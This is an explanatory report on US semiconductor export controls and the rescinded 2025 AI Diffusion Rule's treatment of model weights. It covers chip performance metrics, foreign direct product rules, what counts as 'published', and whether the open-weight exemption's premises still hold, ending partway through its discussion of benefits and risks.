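# US chip export controls and open-weight AI developers in allied countries

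## How US export controls reach chips and AI models abroad

The United States grants or refuses licences to decide which foreign buyers may obtain the most advanced AI chips. It does this under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. From January 2025 until November 2026, the EAR also contained a control on AI models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced the control. It applied only to powerful models that their developers kept private, so it did not cover models published for anyone to download.

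BIS never enforced that rule. It announced the rescission in May 2025 and carried it out on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation mostly about foreign data centres that rent computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. The rescission ended the control on models, but controls on chips remain. They matter to AI developers in places like France, South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates because the US government's ability to withhold chips seems to give it some influence over developers who need them.

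### Model weights and training compute

An AI model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever the user enters. Its designers choose the operations and their arrangement (the architecture), but the output is close to meaningless until the model is trained. During training, the developer feeds the model large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights, which are numbers that set how strongly the result of one operation counts in the next. The finished weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, are stored in a file that holds most of the model's value. The Bureau of Industry and Security observed in the AI Diffusion Rule that architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, whereas producing a new set of weights requires another training run.

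A developer can keep the file or give it away. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models and sells access to them: the customer sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back, and the company can watch for misuse, turn a customer away or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file itself. Anyone can then run it on their own machines and train it further, including to strip out its refusals, and the developer has no way to recall the copies. (Open-weight is a narrower idea than open-source, since the training data and code may stay private.)

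BIS decided which models were powerful enough to control by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), quotes the agency's reasoning that compute is "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. The rule's threshold was 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute by multiplying its parameters by the number of words or word fragments in its training data, then by six. By this estimate, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion fragments takes almost exactly 10^26 operations.

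Training compute is a rough proxy for a model's ability. As data and algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, so a fixed threshold comes to correspond to a higher level of ability than it did when regulators set it. The advantage of compute over tests of the finished model is that a developer can calculate it before training starts.

### How the rules measure a chip

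For chips the unit is total processing performance, or TPP. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100, the chip that the rest of the arithmetic here uses as its yardstick, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP, or about 15,800.

The score includes bit length because chips can run faster at lower precision. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but its score is practically the same because the bit length is half as long.

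Every controlled item has an entry in the US control list, with a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the field (3 is electronics, 4 is computers) and the letter gives the type of item (A is hardware, D is software, E is technology). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and the more powerful ones under its paragraph a. A chip meets 3A090.a in either of two ways:

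- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a "performance density" of 5.92 or more.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It covers small, efficient chips that each fall below 4,800 TPP but that a buyer could acquire in large numbers. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so the chip is controlled regardless of its performance density. A companion entry, 4A090, covers servers and other computers that contain these chips, so buying them already installed does not avoid the controls.

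TPP measures how fast a chip computes, which helps determine how long it takes to reach a given total of training operations. At its 16-bit peak, a single H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster of 25,000 running at 40 percent of peak, a plausible rate for a large training run, would take about four months. Controlling chips is therefore a way to control models, because a handful of smuggled processors would be too slow to train at this scale.

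### Licences, exceptions and presumptions

An item is "subject to the EAR" when it falls under the jurisdiction of US export law. This includes nearly everything in the United States and nearly everything of US origin, wherever it is. It also includes some foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of controlled US parts or were made with US technology or equipment. The main exclusion is for published information, which is the basis for the exemption for open weights.

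An item can be subject to the EAR without needing an export licence, as with an American office chair shipped to Paris. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* describes two separate steps. A company first establishes whether the item is subject to the EAR, then uses the item's classification, destination, end use and end user to determine whether the transaction requires a licence. A licence can be required for an export from the United States, a "reexport" from one foreign country to another, or a "transfer" between parties within a single foreign country. A French company may therefore need a US licence to resell its used servers to another company in France.

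A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction and requires an application. A licence exception lets a company that meets the stated conditions ship without applying. The AI Diffusion Rule created License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which BIS kept when it removed most of the rest. This exception lets private firms outside the most restricted countries receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store such chips. It does not cover chips whose final use is training an AI model. Whether a chip needs a licence can therefore depend on what the recipient plans to do with it.

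When a company must apply for a licence, the EAR usually specifies in advance how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review the application. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant can justify an exception, and many sellers will not bother to apply. Case-by-case review falls between the two. Changing the review policy can affect a good deal of trade even if the licence requirement stays the same. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

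### Country Groups and the chip controls of 2022 to 2024

The EAR sorts countries into lettered groups, and the D groups are for countries that raise particular concerns. D:1 covers national security and includes China, as well as Russia and several other former Soviet states. D:4 covers missile technology and includes much of the Middle East, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo. Gibson Dunn's list of its members in January 2025 includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Haiti and Zimbabwe. Macau is not in D:5, but the chip rules treat it the same way. A country can belong to several groups, and the chip rules have exempted members of D:1 or D:4 that are also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for closer partners. Israel, for instance, is in both D:4 and A:6.

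In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chip-making equipment to China, because it said China's military and security services would use them for weapons design, planning and surveillance. A year later it revised the technical thresholds and extended the chip controls to the rest of country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include the Gulf states. It also began requiring a licence for exports to any country if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in D:5 or Macau, so that a Chinese firm could no longer avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in an unrestricted country. In October 2024 BIS opened a faster route, "validated end user" status, for data-centre owners who accept security conditions and win approval in advance. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips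 depend on, and on more chip-making tools and software. All of these measures aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from particular countries and companies. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, was the first to address large clusters in friendly countries.

### From a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Paris or Abu Dhabi

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and a finished H100 may never enter the United States. A foreign direct product rule still brings it under US law. There are several such rules, including ones for Russia, Iran and supercomputers. As the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains, each has a "product scope", which specifies the kind of item and how its maker produced it, and a second scope, which specifies its destination, end use or end user. An item must fall within both for the rule to apply. The advanced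 computing rule covers AI chips such as the H100.

The chip's classification comes first. Only items in certain control-list entries qualify, 3A090 among them, and the H100 is well inside that.

The chip must also meet one of two conditions on how it is made. The first is that the chip is the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate result of using the technology or software, such as a chip that engineers design with controlled US technology. The second is that the plant, or any "major component" of it, is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, wherever it was built. One such machine is enough for the chips made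 on a production line to meet the second condition. The leading chip factories all rely on such machines, so a foreign chip designer cannot easily avoid the controls by working without Nvidia.

The last element is the destination. Until January 2025, the advanced computing rule applied to a chip only if someone in the transaction knew that it was going to a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule didn't cover a Taiwanese-made chip going to an ordinary French buyer. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced the list of destinations with the word "worldwide", one of the changes that BIS kept in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

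The H100 is now subject to the EAR in both Paris and Abu Dhabi, but the licence requirements differ. France is in none of the three D groups, so an ordinary French company needs no licence, though one whose ultimate parent is Chinese does. The United Arab Emirates is in D:4, so TSMC, Nvidia or a distributor needs a licence or other authorisation to deliver the chip there. Because the US already claims jurisdiction over the chip, it could add a licence requirement for France by amending its own regulations, without consulting the French government.

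BIS's use of these rules has arguably far exceeded its ability to enforce them abroad, according to Gibson Dunn, and the agency has cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Enforcement is less doubtful for new, top-end chips than for most goods, because very few firms can design or make them, and those firms do too much business in the United States, or use too much American equipment in their factories, to ignore BIS.

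### From the chip to the model

None of this automatically gives the US jurisdiction over a model trained on the chip. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the US did claim jurisdiction over the weights of powerful closed models trained anywhere on controlled chips, through a further foreign direct product rule. That claim ended in November 2026, along with ECCN 4E091, the control-list entry for such weights.

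BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could lawfully rent one in a third country. The November 2026 rule restricts this by requiring a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

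BIS has therefore shown that it can write chip rules that depend on who does the computing and, to some extent, on what the computing is for. Publishing a model's weights is further removed from the hardware. A supplier can decline to ship a chip, but published weights can be anywhere in minutes. The question is whether control over the chips gives any control over what developers do with the models they train on them.

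## Which model weights the January 2025 rule controlled and what counted as published

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights through ECCN 4E091. The entry's heading covers "'parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'", and two notes exclude published weights and some closed ones. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS never enforced the rule, so the entry's effects have to be inferred from its text.

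### What counted towards the threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined parameters as any values a model learns during training. It defined operations as the arithmetic in all of the model's training, including fine-tuning (later training that adapts a finished model) but excluding data collection. BIS also explained the usual estimate of training compute, which is six operations for each parameter and each item of training data. Running the model forwards takes two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to correct the weights takes the other four.

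The count could also include operations that the developer never ran. Many developers train models partly on synthetic data, which other models produce. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

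Suppose a lab spends 7 × 10^25 operations training a new model, 15 percent of them on unpublished text from a private model. Generating the text took 10^24 operations, and training the private model took 4 × 10^25. The total is 1.11 × 10^26, so the new model is over the threshold. If the lab had generated the same text with an open-weight model, the total would have been 7.1 × 10^25, well under the threshold.

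### Who could receive closed weights

A developer needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer the weights of a model above the threshold, whatever the destination. Selling access to the model over the internet involved none of these, and BIS stated that it was placing no new restrictions on such access.

Most recipients would have found a licence hard to get, because BIS set a presumption of denial for any end user with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, outside the United States and eighteen other listed places. The list included France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but not Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India or the Gulf states. BIS justified this strictness by arguing that anyone can copy weights with ordinary computers, so a single leak might give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model could do.

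License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) let firms from the listed countries receive the weights without applying for a licence. A firm located in a listed country qualified if its headquarters and ultimate parent were also in listed countries. It could also store the weights in most other countries, excluding Macau and country group D:5 (which includes China), if the facility met US security guidelines. The guidelines included keeping the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data, limiting how fast data could leave through any interface, vetting staff, and having an outside assessor confirm each year that the site met US government security standards. A US company could therefore have kept its best model in its own data centre in Abu Dhabi, while an Emirati company there would have needed a licence to receive a copy.

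*Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (Federal Register, 2016) set out BIS's policy that showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Applied to weights, this policy could have required a Paris lab to get a US licence before an Indian engineer worked on the lab's own model. BIS avoided this by exempting permanent regular employees of firms headquartered in the listed countries.

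### Models trained abroad on US-controlled chips

Weights trained in the United States are subject to the EAR because they are located there. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a new foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l), to cover weights trained elsewhere. The advanced computing rule already brought foreign-made chips under US law, and the new rule extended US law to models trained on them.

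The rule covered foreign-made weights by treating a data centre as a kind of factory. Such weights fell under the rule if they met the description in 4E091 and if the "plant" that produced them, or a major component of it, was itself subject to the EAR and classified under one of several listed entries. These entries included 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for the computers that contain them. BIS explained that chips and servers would count as major components. The destination scope was worldwide.

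If a French company had trained a model in Paris on H100s using 10^26 operations or more, the weights would have been subject to the EAR even if all the staff and data were French, because the chips are subject to the EAR and the weights are their product. The company could not have avoided the rule by fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled hardware afterwards or by compressing it, because a note to the rule covered weights that a developer had modified in these ways.

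BIS expected the rule to reach nearly every foreign model of this size, because it believed nobody could train one without advanced chips and had found many foreign developers using chips made with US technology. Most companies in the listed countries would have noticed little effect until a customer from outside those countries asked for a copy of the weights, since License Exception AIA covered dealings among them.

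### How far anyone could train a published model

Note 1 to the entry excluded all published weights from the control because BIS judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. It also excluded private models that a developer had derived from published ones, as long as the additional training did not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations defined in Note 2, whichever was higher.

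The operations defined in Note 2 are the number needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, using the most efficient published methods. If N stands for that number, the allowance for further training was:

the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 and 0.25 × N.

Suppose N is 2 × 10^26. A quarter of that is 5 × 10^25, which is higher than the fixed figure. A bank downloads the leading open-weight model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and uses another 4 × 10^25 to adapt it to its own records. The bank's private version has now had 2.4 × 10^26 operations of training, far over the threshold, but it is not controlled because the bank's own training is within the 5 × 10^25 limit. If the bank had used 6 × 10^25, Note 1 would not have applied, and its version would have fallen under 4E091.

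When N is small, the fixed figure applies. For example, if N is 8 × 10^25, a quarter of N is only 2 × 10^25, so the allowance is the fixed 2.5 × 10^25.

BIS gave the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25 in the rule's introductory explanation, but the entry itself, which is the part with legal force, has 2.5 × 10^25. The higher figure also makes more sense, since it is exactly 25 percent of the 10^26 threshold.

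Under Note 2, the 25 percent allowance is based on the operations an efficient developer would need to match the most advanced open-weight model, which may be fewer than were used to train it. The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) instead describes the 25 percent as a share of the operations "used to train the most advanced open-weight model". If the leading open model took 3 × 10^26 operations but a developer could match it with 2 × 10^26 by following published methods, the allowance would be 5 × 10^25, not 7.5 × 10^25.

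### A floor that rose with each better open model

Note 2 also used N to exempt closed models unrelated to published ones if they were trained with fewer than N operations. The effective threshold for control was therefore the higher of 10^26 and N.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Note 2 would initially have exempted no closed models. If somebody then published a model that took, for example, 3 × 10^26 operations to match, every closed model below 3 × 10^26 would have been exempt. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker closed model when a stronger one was available to download. New open releases could raise this threshold, N, but nothing in the note would have lowered it. BIS provided that N should not fall as algorithms improved, so that exporters could rely on it.

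Note 2 had no condition on the publisher's nationality, so a Chinese company could have lifted a US control on US companies' closed models by publishing a capable enough model of its own.

BIS said this part of the rule spared closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the note compares training compute rather than capability. With N at 3 × 10^26, a company that used secret techniques to build the world's most capable model with 2.5 × 10^26 operations could have exported it freely, while a company that used 4 × 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model would have needed a licence. The first case is plausible: BIS observed that closed developers' proprietary methods let them get more capability from the same compute.

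Calculating N would also have been difficult. Someone had to decide which published model was the most advanced, "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" that the note did not name, and then estimate how little computation a developer would need to match it. An exporter could rely on guidance from BIS, or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy if they had issued any, or could ask BIS to classify the model. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review predicted problems.

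### The definition of "published"

Both notes depend on a definition that BIS wrote long before it thought of controlling AI models. In the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified technology or software is published when it has been made "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section gives five examples:

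- subscriptions open to any individual who wants one;
- libraries and other collections open to the public;
- unlimited distribution at a conference or exhibition that the interested public can attend;
- public dissemination in any form, including on a public website; and
- submission to co-authors, journal editors, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention that the material will become public if they accept it.

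BIS knew this wording was generous when it adopted it in 2016. One commenter had called internet posting a loophole because a website might be obscure and a posting brief, and another had warned of intentional abuse. BIS confirmed in the Federal Register that anything published this way is not subject to the EAR, even technology that was controlled the day before.

A commenter also asked about information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed that the definition did not address this and left the matter to other laws. A thief who posted a company's weights online could face prosecution, but the weights would arguably count as published, so export law would no longer cover them.

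BIS noted that the wording is substantially the same as the definitions in four multilateral export control regimes. One of these is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which the United States and many of its allies coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. An allied government that follows those regimes probably has a similar exemption in its own law.

Section 734.7 has two exceptions. Some encryption software stays subject to the EAR after publication, as do certain files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. BIS can evidently write controls that still apply after publication, but it chose not to do so for model weights.

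### Licences, forms and consortia

Developers often attach conditions to the weights they post. For example, a licence may let anyone download a model but forbid military use and require large companies to pay. Such a model appears to count as published, because the terms limit what people do with the weights, not who may have them. The Federal Register notice supports this reading, since BIS stated there that copyright protections are not the kind of restriction it had in mind. Similarly, an older EAR provision on encryption, reproduced by the legal database Casemine, treated source code as publicly available even if companies had to pay a fee or royalty on products they developed with it.

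A ban on passing the file to others is harder to classify. If it forbids only what copyright already would, the model resembles a book on sale in a shop, which is published although the buyer may not make copies. But a contract that requires each recipient to keep the weights secret plainly restricts further dissemination, and the definition of "published" allows no such restriction. A licence that lets people redistribute the weights except to certain countries probably fails the definition as well, even if the developer has put the model on a public site.

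If an approval form collects a name and an email address and then releases the file to everyone, the weights seem no less public than a magazine that any individual can subscribe to. On a similar point, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of answers to common questions, says that a library with access controls for physical security is still open to the public. Universities can be more cautious. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* gives material on a website "with no access controls" as an example of publicly available technology.

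If the developer reads the applications and turns some people down, the weights are no longer available to "any individual", so the better reading is that they are not published. That may change if even one approved user who is free to share the file posts it on an open site, where the public can get it.

Sharing weights with a consortium is usually not publication. If forty universities and companies exchange a model under a confidentiality agreement, they have not made it available to the public. A consortium that anyone qualified can join has a better case. Before 2016, the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software* included material in media available to "a community of persons interested in the subject matter". BIS has since dropped those words but said it was keeping the same scope. In its 2016 answers, BIS describes an open gathering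 as one that all interested and technically qualified people can attend, for a fee reasonably related to the cost of holding it. By analogy, a consortium with open membership, modest fees and no limits on sharing might qualify, but probably not if it charged members a share of the training costs.

Sharing before a release is easier to defend. A developer that sends weights to outside researchers for testing, and plans to post them if the tests go well, can cite the definition's last example. That example was written with manuscripts in mind, but it also covers datasets, algorithms and "some other representation of knowledge". The researchers would have to be doing fundamental research, and the developer would have to actually intend to publish the weights.

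### A Gulf lab that must collect its weights first

The definition causes the most trouble when a developer plans to publish the weights but needs to move them first. For example, a lab headquartered in Abu Dhabi might rent a cluster in the United States, train a model there with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and plan to post the weights after a month of testing in Abu Dhabi.

On the day training ends, the weights exist only on the American servers. Nobody has published them and the model is above the threshold, so sending them to Abu Dhabi is an export controlled under 4E091. License Exception AIA does not apply because the lab is headquartered outside the listed countries, and BIS would review a license application with a presumption of denial.

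The cloud company would also have had reason to worry. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that exporters should look into before going ahead with a transaction. The AI Diffusion Rule added red flag 28, for companies that provide computing to train a 4E091 model for a customer from outside the listed countries. The company should ask whether the customer intends to export the model. If so, it should apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. If neither did, BIS might treat the company as having aided a violation. BIS especially had in mind a foreign firm's US subsidiary, which could receive the weights inside the country and then send them to its parent. The National Law Review commentary called this a possible "vast expansion" of export law into training services provided within the United States.

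The simplest solution is for the lab not to keep the model at home for a month before release. It can test the model remotely on the American cluster, post the weights from there to a public website, and then download them as anyone else can. Under older guidance in *15 C.F.R. Part 734, Supplement No. 1*, a researcher who plans to publish results in a paper needs no licence, because the publication itself will make them public. The same reasoning should apply to uploading the weights.

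A second route is the exclusion for fundamental research. BIS defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and on which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. BIS explained in the Federal Register that such research falls outside the EAR because the researchers intend to publish it. A university institute that always releases its models could therefore argue that its weights were never subject to the EAR, even while they were unpublished and stored on the American servers. A company that waits for test results before deciding whether to release would have a poor claim, and so might a lab that had promised a government the right to block publication. For research funded by the US government, the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lets the work qualify despite such a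 promise, but only once the researchers have satisfied the government's controls and are free to publish. Note 1 to 4E091 cites only the definition of "published", so a lab relying on the research exclusion would have had to argue from the EAR's general provisions.

Renting a cluster in France would have added an obstacle for a developer from outside the listed countries. To receive controlled chips without a licence, a French cloud company would have had to certify that it would not rent them to such customers for training 4E091 models unless BIS agreed. Its supplier would have had to send the certification to BIS once the company's chips reached 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. An intention to publish the model might not have helped, because the certification covered training, which happens before publication.

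The lab might not have been able to train the model at home either, because a data-centre owner that got its chips as a validated end user had to accept a similar ban on training 4E091 models outside the listed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security added that none of its conditions for validated end users should "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". That sentence plainly protects the release of a finished model, but it is doubtful that it would also have excused the training beforehand.

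### What a Paris lab could do with its model

A French lab with French owners faced fewer obstacles. Suppose it had trained a model in Paris on H100s with 2 × 10^26 operations, and no open model was good enough for Note 2 to exempt the lab's model from control. Under the January 2025 rule, the lab would have had the following options.

| What the lab does with the weights | What it would have needed from BIS |
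|---|---|
| Keeps them on its own servers in France and sells access online | No licence |
| Gives a copy to a German or Japanese company in that company's home country | No licence, under License Exception AIA |
| Stores a copy in its own data centre in Brazil | No licence, if the site meets the security guidelines |
| Gives a copy to a Swiss hospital | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Gives a copy to the Paris branch of a Swiss bank | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
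| Posts them online for anyone to download, in China or elsewhere | No licence |

The rule controlled the lab's weights only while they were unpublished. The lab would therefore have needed the US government's permission to give one hospital in Geneva a confidential copy, but not to publish the weights for the whole world.

The strength of this incentive would have depended on the lab's business. A company that sells access over the internet had little reason to publish, since the control did not apply to its sales and publication would have given its product to competitors. The incentive would have been stronger for developers whose customers want to run the model on their own machines, as banks, hospitals and governments often do, and especially for those with customers outside the listed countries. Such a developer could have published the weights under a licence that required commercial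 users to pay, and so kept some of its income.

The release might also have helped the developer's competitors. If the model was the most capable one published, and matching it took close to 2 × 10^26 operations, N would have risen to about that figure. The rule would then have stopped controlling other companies' closed models below that figure too, including those of American companies that had published nothing.

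## Why open weights were exempt and whether the reasons still hold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted published weights deliberately and explained why in the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, the commentary printed before the regulations themselves. Its argument has four premises:

- no known open-weight model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train;
- the most advanced open-weight models were less powerful than the most advanced closed ones, partly because their developers had used less compute and partly because closed developers had better private methods;
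- the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now"; and
- exempting published weights was consistent with BIS's general practice.

The last of these reasons is about law and habit. The others describe AI as it stood in January 2025, and BIS expected they might stop being true.

### What NTIA recommended instead of restrictions

BIS took much of its reasoning from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which is also part of the Commerce Department. NTIA's July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, concluded that there was too little evidence about the marginal risk of open weights (the risk they add to what already exists) either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A ban would have made that evidence harder to get, because outside researchers learn a lot from models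 they can download.

NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. Officials would choose an indicator and a threshold for each risk and work out possible responses beforehand. Closed models would provide early warning, since open models tend to acquire the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". Its length matters because a restriction does little good once somebody has published a model with that ability.

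If the evidence passed a threshold, the strictest possible response was to bar all public distribution of a model. A milder one was to let the public use the model online but not download it. NTIA also wanted the government to define which models should be tested before their weights were published. It warned that restrictions would depend significantly on other countries agreeing to similar ones, and admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks.

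BIS repeated the promise in its own rule, saying the government would "continue to actively monitor risks that could arise from open-weight models" and consider how to respond if those risks grew.

The monitoring continued under the Trump administration. In November 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking and described it as the most capable Chinese model at its release. CAISI has since tested several more. It publishes the models' scores and how they compare with American models, but the government has not publicly said what score would be the threshold for action.

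### Whether any open-weight model has passed 10^26 operations

In January 2025, the largest published training compute figure for an open-weight model was probably Meta's for Llama 3.1 405B, about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Most leading open models since then seem to have used far less. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, published compute estimates in May 2026 alongside its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

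| Model | Developer | Weights | Released | Estimated operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI (China) | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

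Half a year after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored about as well on roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. Epoch labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but the difference would be very large even if they were wrong by a factor of several.

The strongest candidate for a Chinese open model above the threshold is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card, gives it 2.8 trillion parameters, but only 104 billion of them are active for any one word fragment. Training compute depends on the active ones. By the usual rule of six operations for each active parameter and each fragment of training data, reaching 10^26 would take:

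10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14, or 160 trillion fragments.

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that an earlier model with 32 billion active parameters was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3 × 10^24 operations. K3 would have needed ten times as much data as that model to reach the threshold of 10^26. With three times as much, it would have taken about 3 × 10^25 operations. Later rounds of training add to this total, but K3 is probably still below the threshold.

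An American company could pass the threshold by publishing an old model. According to TechBriefly (2026), Elon Musk confirmed in February 2026 that xAI would open Grok 3, which it had trained on a cluster of about 200,000 chips. If those chips were comparable to H100s and all of them trained the model at 40 percent of peak speed, they would have passed 10^26 operations in about two weeks. xAI does not appear to have released the weights yet.

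When BIS counts the compute used to train a model, it could include the compute behind a private model whose output the developer trained on. Some in Washington allege that Chinese developers have trained their models on the answers of closed American ones, a practice known as distillation. If a developer did this on a large enough scale, BIS's method could put its total above 10^26 operations even if it had used only a few septillion itself, and only the developer would know.

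So the premise is probably still true, but it matters much less than it did. BIS chose 10^26 operations because government experts expected models trained with that much compute to make dangerous activities significantly easier. Open developers have since matched some of those models with less compute. The rule's floor for closed models would have had the same problem. Grok 4 would have remained subject to export controls even after Kimi K2.5 overtook it, because matching Kimi K2.5 takes far fewer than 10^26 operations.

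### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as the time from when a closed model first reached a score to the release of an open model that matched it. This lag depends on the tests used. Epoch AI has measured it on its general index since 2025, and its *Open-weight models* also gives results for cyber skills and for visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's own aggregate measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared models on 70 narrow cyber tests, and Clark (2026) quotes its findings in *Import AI 465*.

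| Measure | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General index, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Aggregate capability, CAISI, in Digital Watch | April 2026 | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Narrow cyber tests, UK AISI, in Clark | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
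| Cyber index, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |

BIS's claim that open models are weaker is therefore still right. It is less clear whether the gap is widening or narrowing. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models gained ground on its tests, but they slipped slightly on Epoch's general index. I would not read much into a one-month difference.

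Kimi K3 briefly made the gap look smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results on a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A lag of a few months can evidently mean a large difference in capability.

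These lags also roughly measure NTIA's policymaking runway, and four to eight months is short. BIS took eighteen months from announcing the end of the AI Diffusion Rule to publishing the rescission. A government that waited for a closed model to show a dangerous ability before starting to write a rule on open weights would very likely finish after somebody had published an open-weight model with the same ability. If it wants to restrict releases, it has to agree on the thresholds and the legal instrument beforehand.

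### Whether the benefits still outweigh the risks

In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that open weights benefit small research groups working on safety and cyber defence, small firms with specialised knowledge, and governments that want to assess a model's risks for themselves. As a commercial example, it cited translation software, where small companies had built many of the best products on open models.

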